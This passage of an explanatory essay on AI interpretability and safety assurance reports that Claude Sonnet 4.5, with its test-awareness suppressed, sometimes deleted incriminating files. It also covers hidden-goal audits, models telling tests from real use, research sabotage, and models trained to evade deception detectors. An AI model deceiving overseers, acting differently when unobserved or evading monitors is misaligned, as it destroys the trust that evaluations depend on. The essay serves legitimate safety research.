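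Google DeepMind's team adopted this approach as a whole later in 2025. It calls complete reverse-engineering one bet among several and accepts that much of its current work isn't mechanistic interpretability. The team also no longer believes that looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous than observing what it does, a belief that had attracted people who wanted guarantees to the field. It now thinks either kind of evidence can mislead.

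### What happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example is more complicated than a fall in bad behaviour to 0% followed by a rise to about 8%. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, its safety report on the model, describes the experiment in detail. In the main test, the model read 100 invented scenarios that gave it a chance to do something unethical, such as deleting incriminating files. It never did, but more than 80% of the time it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

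Anthropic's researchers wanted to know how the model would act if it were less aware of being tested. One of their methods had three steps:

1. Run the model on two short texts, one describing an AI undergoing a test and the other an AI having an ordinary conversation.
2. Subtract the second set of activations from the first, at the last token of each text. The result is a direction *v* that should roughly represent being tested.
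3. Run the model on the scenarios, and at every token replace its activations *x* with *x* − *cv*, where the number *c* sets the strength of the change.

They made four directions from pairs of texts like these and took ten more from a sparse autoencoder, choosing entries with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". Suppressing any of the fourteen made the model mention tests less often. The most effective ones raised the rate of bad behaviour to 8% or 9%, but most gave between 0% and 5%. The researchers repeated the experiment on two other sets of scenarios:

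| Scenarios | How often the model mentioned a test | Bad behaviour, unmodified | Highest rate with awareness suppressed | Bad behaviour in the older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not stated |

Subtracting anything from a model's activations might make it behave worse, so the researchers also subtracted ten random sparse autoencoder entries at the same strength. Subtracting these reduced the remarks about tests by less and produced no bad behaviour. This is good evidence that the chosen directions had some specific effect. It doesn't rule out that one of them also represented part of the model's sense of right and wrong, in which case subtracting it would worsen behaviour for a reason unrelated to tests. Anthropic thinks this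 unlikely, since the pairs of texts don't mention good or bad behaviour.

In one scenario, the model worked for a company and had been sharing the company's confidential techniques with students. A scan was about to expose this, but the model could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. The unmodified model refused to delete them and didn't mention a test. With one of the directions suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. So awareness of a test may affect a model's behaviour even when its answer doesn't reveal that awareness, although suppressing the direction might also have impaired the model's reasoning.

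If a model showed no failures in 100 scenarios, the rule of three would put its failure rate below about 3%, provided that it behaves the same way in use. The experiment gave a specific reason to doubt that assumption but no better estimate of the failure rate. The 8% or 9% figure is the highest from fourteen attempts, and the researchers had adjusted the strength of the change to get the largest visible effect without garbling the model's answers. Nobody knows how closely a model with suppressed awareness resembles the same model in ordinary use.

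Anthropic also points out that noticing a test might remind the model of its principles, so the result doesn't require a scheming model. Sonnet 4.5 still behaved better than Sonnet 4 when its awareness of being tested was suppressed. An earlier version from the same training run got much worse under the same treatment, which suggests some of the later improvement was real. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 was very likely among the most trustworthy models yet released, but that tests needed to be more realistic, because even perfectly understanding how a model behaves in contrived tests wouldn't be enough.

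In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda drew a blunter lesson, that years of work on near-complete understanding had been useless here and a simple subtraction had worked. This slightly understates what sparse autoencoders contributed. The researchers had used one to compare versions of the model, and found that the entry for fake or suspicious content became more active on such scenarios during training. In a separate set of longer simulated conversations, suppressing that entry was one of the two changes that most clearly increased several kinds of worrying behaviour. The autoencoder therefore helped show what had changed, even though nobody needed a complete account of the model.

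### Hidden goals and release decisions

Anthropic's researchers didn't know the right answer in the Sonnet 4.5 case. Marks and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2025 experiment by giving a model a hidden goal, so they could check whether the investigators had found it. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that most of the teams found the goal, and that a team with a sparse autoencoder won.

The team that failed could only prompt the model and had no access to its weights or training data. Outside auditors often have no more access than that. An auditor of a commercial model also has no known answer to check against, so if a search finds nothing, there may be no hidden goal or the auditor may have missed it.

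AI companies already use such methods when they assess new models. *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary of part of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists analyses of the model's internals alongside tests of its behaviour. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. The model also mentions significantly more often than earlier models did that it is being tested. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects on behaviour but considers the trend worth watching closely. These analyses inform a company's judgement about a release, but they don't put a limit on how often the model will misbehave.

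One critic argued in 2026 that the pragmatic approach is a trap, because interpretability researchers have to do the extra work of examining a model's internals while competing on task scores with people who skip that work. The critic predicted that the projects that survive will be those that raise a score, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. The critic's example is a technique in which one language model describes another's activations in words. Its inventors acknowledge that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the description may include things the activation doesn't contain. The technique could therefore be useful without explaining anything.

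Google DeepMind's essay already addresses part of this criticism by allowing a task to be a test of understanding, such as finding a hidden goal or predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving. But the essay's own account of Jack Lindsey's team partly supports the critic. The team's Sonnet 4.5 work began with curiosity about what would happen if the model believed it was in real use, and Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful for checking a result at the end but not particularly so along the way. Google DeepMind's team thinks Lindsey's group can work this way because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models.

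### Arguments that stop short of proof

Some researchers want to combine partial evidence of this kind into an explicit argument called a safety case. Engineers already write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways. Each starts with a claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use, breaks the claim into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes four kinds of argument a developer could make about an AI system: that it is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it from causing one, that it is trustworthy although it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

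Like the guarantee for the sorting program, a safety case has a claim, assumptions and something a doubter can examine. But the doubter has to judge whether the evidence is good enough, and can't settle the matter by running a proof checker. Suppose a developer argued that Sonnet 4.5 rarely misuses its access to files, and cited the 100 scenarios. A reviewer could ask for evidence that the model acts the same way when it doesn't suspect a test, and the experiment with suppressed awareness would count against the assumption that it does. Without a written argument, it is easy to miss that the conclusion depends on this assumption.

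The main weakness of safety cases is that they can look complete and still omit the way the system will actually fail. The company that wants to release a model usually also writes its safety case, and will find supporting evidence more readily than objections. Engineers in older industries can partly correct for this with decades of accident records. AI developers have few comparable records for systems that might deceive them, and no agreed way to judge how much confidence each piece of evidence deserves.

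### Building networks that people can read

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, still thinks the field should try to understand networks fully. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he compares partial methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works. The fix may fail later, and nobody can predict when without knowing why it worked. He expects the first AI systems with general human-level abilities to be very different from current models, so he wants knowledge that will still apply to them.

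Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, avoid some of the difficulty of reading an ordinary network by training transformers whose weights are mostly zero. They trained the models on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron therefore has few connections, and the network has less opportunity to spread one concept over many neurons.

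To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it with an average loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation. On average, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. When they removed the circuit but left the rest of the network intact, performance on the task fell sharply.

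One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. Gao and colleagues could draw the whole circuit, a large improvement on earlier explanations that treated entire attention heads as single parts.

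They also used an explanation to predict an unfamiliar mistake. To close a list, the model needs one closing bracket for a simple list and two for a list inside another list. They found that it estimates the depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. If two opening brackets appear among 10 tokens, the average is 0.2, and the model correctly recognises a list inside a list. If the same list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the model should mistake it for a simple list. Longer lists did fool the model in this way, and also fooled ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting errors on new kinds of input is much stronger evidence for an explanation than a good score on the inputs used to find it.

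These are still explanations of very small parts of small models. Gao and colleagues worked out three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. The other 32 presumably do something else. To show that the model contains no harmful mechanism, someone would have to explain those 32 and the connections of every other component.

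*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) makes some progress on the rest of the network by trying to explain single weights, without starting from a task. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have an explanation people can understand, far more than in ordinary models. The zero weights need no explanation. But one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so a list of explained weights does not yet explain what the model does.

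Inefficiency is a bigger obstacle. Gao and colleagues call their models extremely inefficient to train and run, and consider them unlikely ever to match the leading models. They have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The Gemma model in Google DeepMind's harmful-intent tests is small by commercial standards, yet it has 9 billion weights, hundreds of times as many. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked in a comment on Gao's forum post about the paper how the method could scale to the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons.

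OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the work "a very ambitious bet" and suggests reducing the compute it requires, either by training sparse models more efficiently or by extracting sparse circuits from ordinary models. Gao and colleagues have preliminary results on the second approach. They train a sparse model alongside an existing one, using small networks called bridges to translate activations between the two. The sparse model then serves as a readable substitute for the original. To guarantee anything about the original, a developer would also need to limit the translation error, which is the same difficulty that sparse autoencoders have.

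Gao thinks researchers could address the problem of scale by first building a fully readable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018, and then using what they learn to make a readable GPT-2. He also thinks the field has good ways to measure progress, because every current method scores zero on the strictest existing tests, which leaves plenty of room to improve. Google DeepMind's team sees some progress on readable models but no sign that they will become efficient enough for leading systems.

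A commenter on Gao's essay made a more basic objection, that a large model has absorbed more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Answering one question at a time does not avoid this problem, because a perfect answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, which again requires all the detail. If Gao would settle for answers that are probably right, the commenter saw little difference between his ambition and the pragmatic approach. ARC's programme is one attempt to keep the ambition, by seeking explanations that an algorithm can use and no person needs to understand.

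Another commenter defended Gao, arguing that partial methods may stop working once developers rely on them. If a company trains a model until a detector no longer finds deception, the training may teach the model to deceive in a form the detector misses. A full explanation should be harder to evade and would help developers correct the cause. The commenter estimated that the approach might need ten years and a lot of help from AI systems. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible.

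### Proofs about the system's surroundings

A different group of researchers wants to prove properties of the network's effects without interpreting its internals. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, presents a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

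Suppose an AI system schedules the power stations on an electricity grid. The world model would describe how current flows through the lines, and the specification would require every line to stay within its limit. Each time the AI proposes a schedule, the verifier either proves that the schedule meets this requirement or rejects it. Nobody has to know how the AI arrived at the schedule, or whether it was trying to cause harm. Amin's system for checking changes to an interpreter applies a similar principle to software instead of the physical world. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up the Safeguarded AI programme, originally under Dalrymple, to develop tools for this approach.

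This moves the hardest part of the guarantee from the network to the world model. Engineers understand power lines well, but a schedule could also cause harm through something the model leaves out, such as a signal to a hostile hacker. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that a proof concerns only symbols, and that nobody has models of people, living cells or societies accurate enough for proofs about the dangers that worry AI safety researchers most. Even a good model would need detailed, current data about the actual situation. Supporters can reply that a world model may include uncertainty, and that a bound on the probability of harm would still be valuable. They would then have to establish that the model's range of uncertainty includes the truth, which infra-Bayesian agents also have to assume.

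Verifying a system against a specification looks most realistic when the system has a narrow job and well-understood surroundings. A general assistant talks to millions of people about any subject, and its effects depend on what those people believe and do next. A verifier could check the code the assistant writes, but it could not check the assistant's advice about a marriage.

### Theory on a longer horizon, and policy first

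Agent foundations research continues outside MIRI, the organisation that founded it. In its 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that its Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June and carry on as independent researchers. As AI advanced, Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team and sponsored it within MIRI, grew more pessimistic that this type of work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered changing the team's focus, or making it a separate group that would raise its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided it was best to part ways. They praised the team's research and called it "a true attempt" at one of humanity's most important problems.

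MIRI's stated reasons were about time, and the announcement doesn't imply that the theorems were wrong or the questions misguided. A MIRI employee later described the team as a clear success in its day. Its former members join a scattered group that includes Altair, Demski, Kosoy and Wentworth. Most of the group hope for a theory that will eventually apply to real agents, but don't promise one by a particular date.

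MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 and published its reasoning in early 2024. It put policy and public communication ahead of research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity had far better knowledge and justified confidence in it. If governments weren't ready to agree, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should first find ways to enhance human intelligence and leave the problem of aligning smarter-than-human AI to those who are enhanced, rather than attempt it with present human abilities.

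Unlike Nanda, MIRI has not lowered its standard of assurance. It has concluded that researchers won't meet the standard soon, so developers should wait. MIRI's leaders thought that pursuing this through policy was very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan they knew of was even less likely to. However, the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously in 2023 than MIRI's leaders had expected.

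People inside and outside MIRI objected to the change. One staff member dissented in the announcement, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium and long term. The dissenter also thought that technical arguments for government advisers and decision-makers at AI companies would achieve more than philosophical arguments for the public, and suggested using the Agent Foundations experience to develop theory that could support safety standards. A reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from technical work that might have solved the problem. By late 2025, MIRI was spending about $7 million a year, mostly on communications, governance and running costs, and supported only a small amount of technical alignment research in-house.
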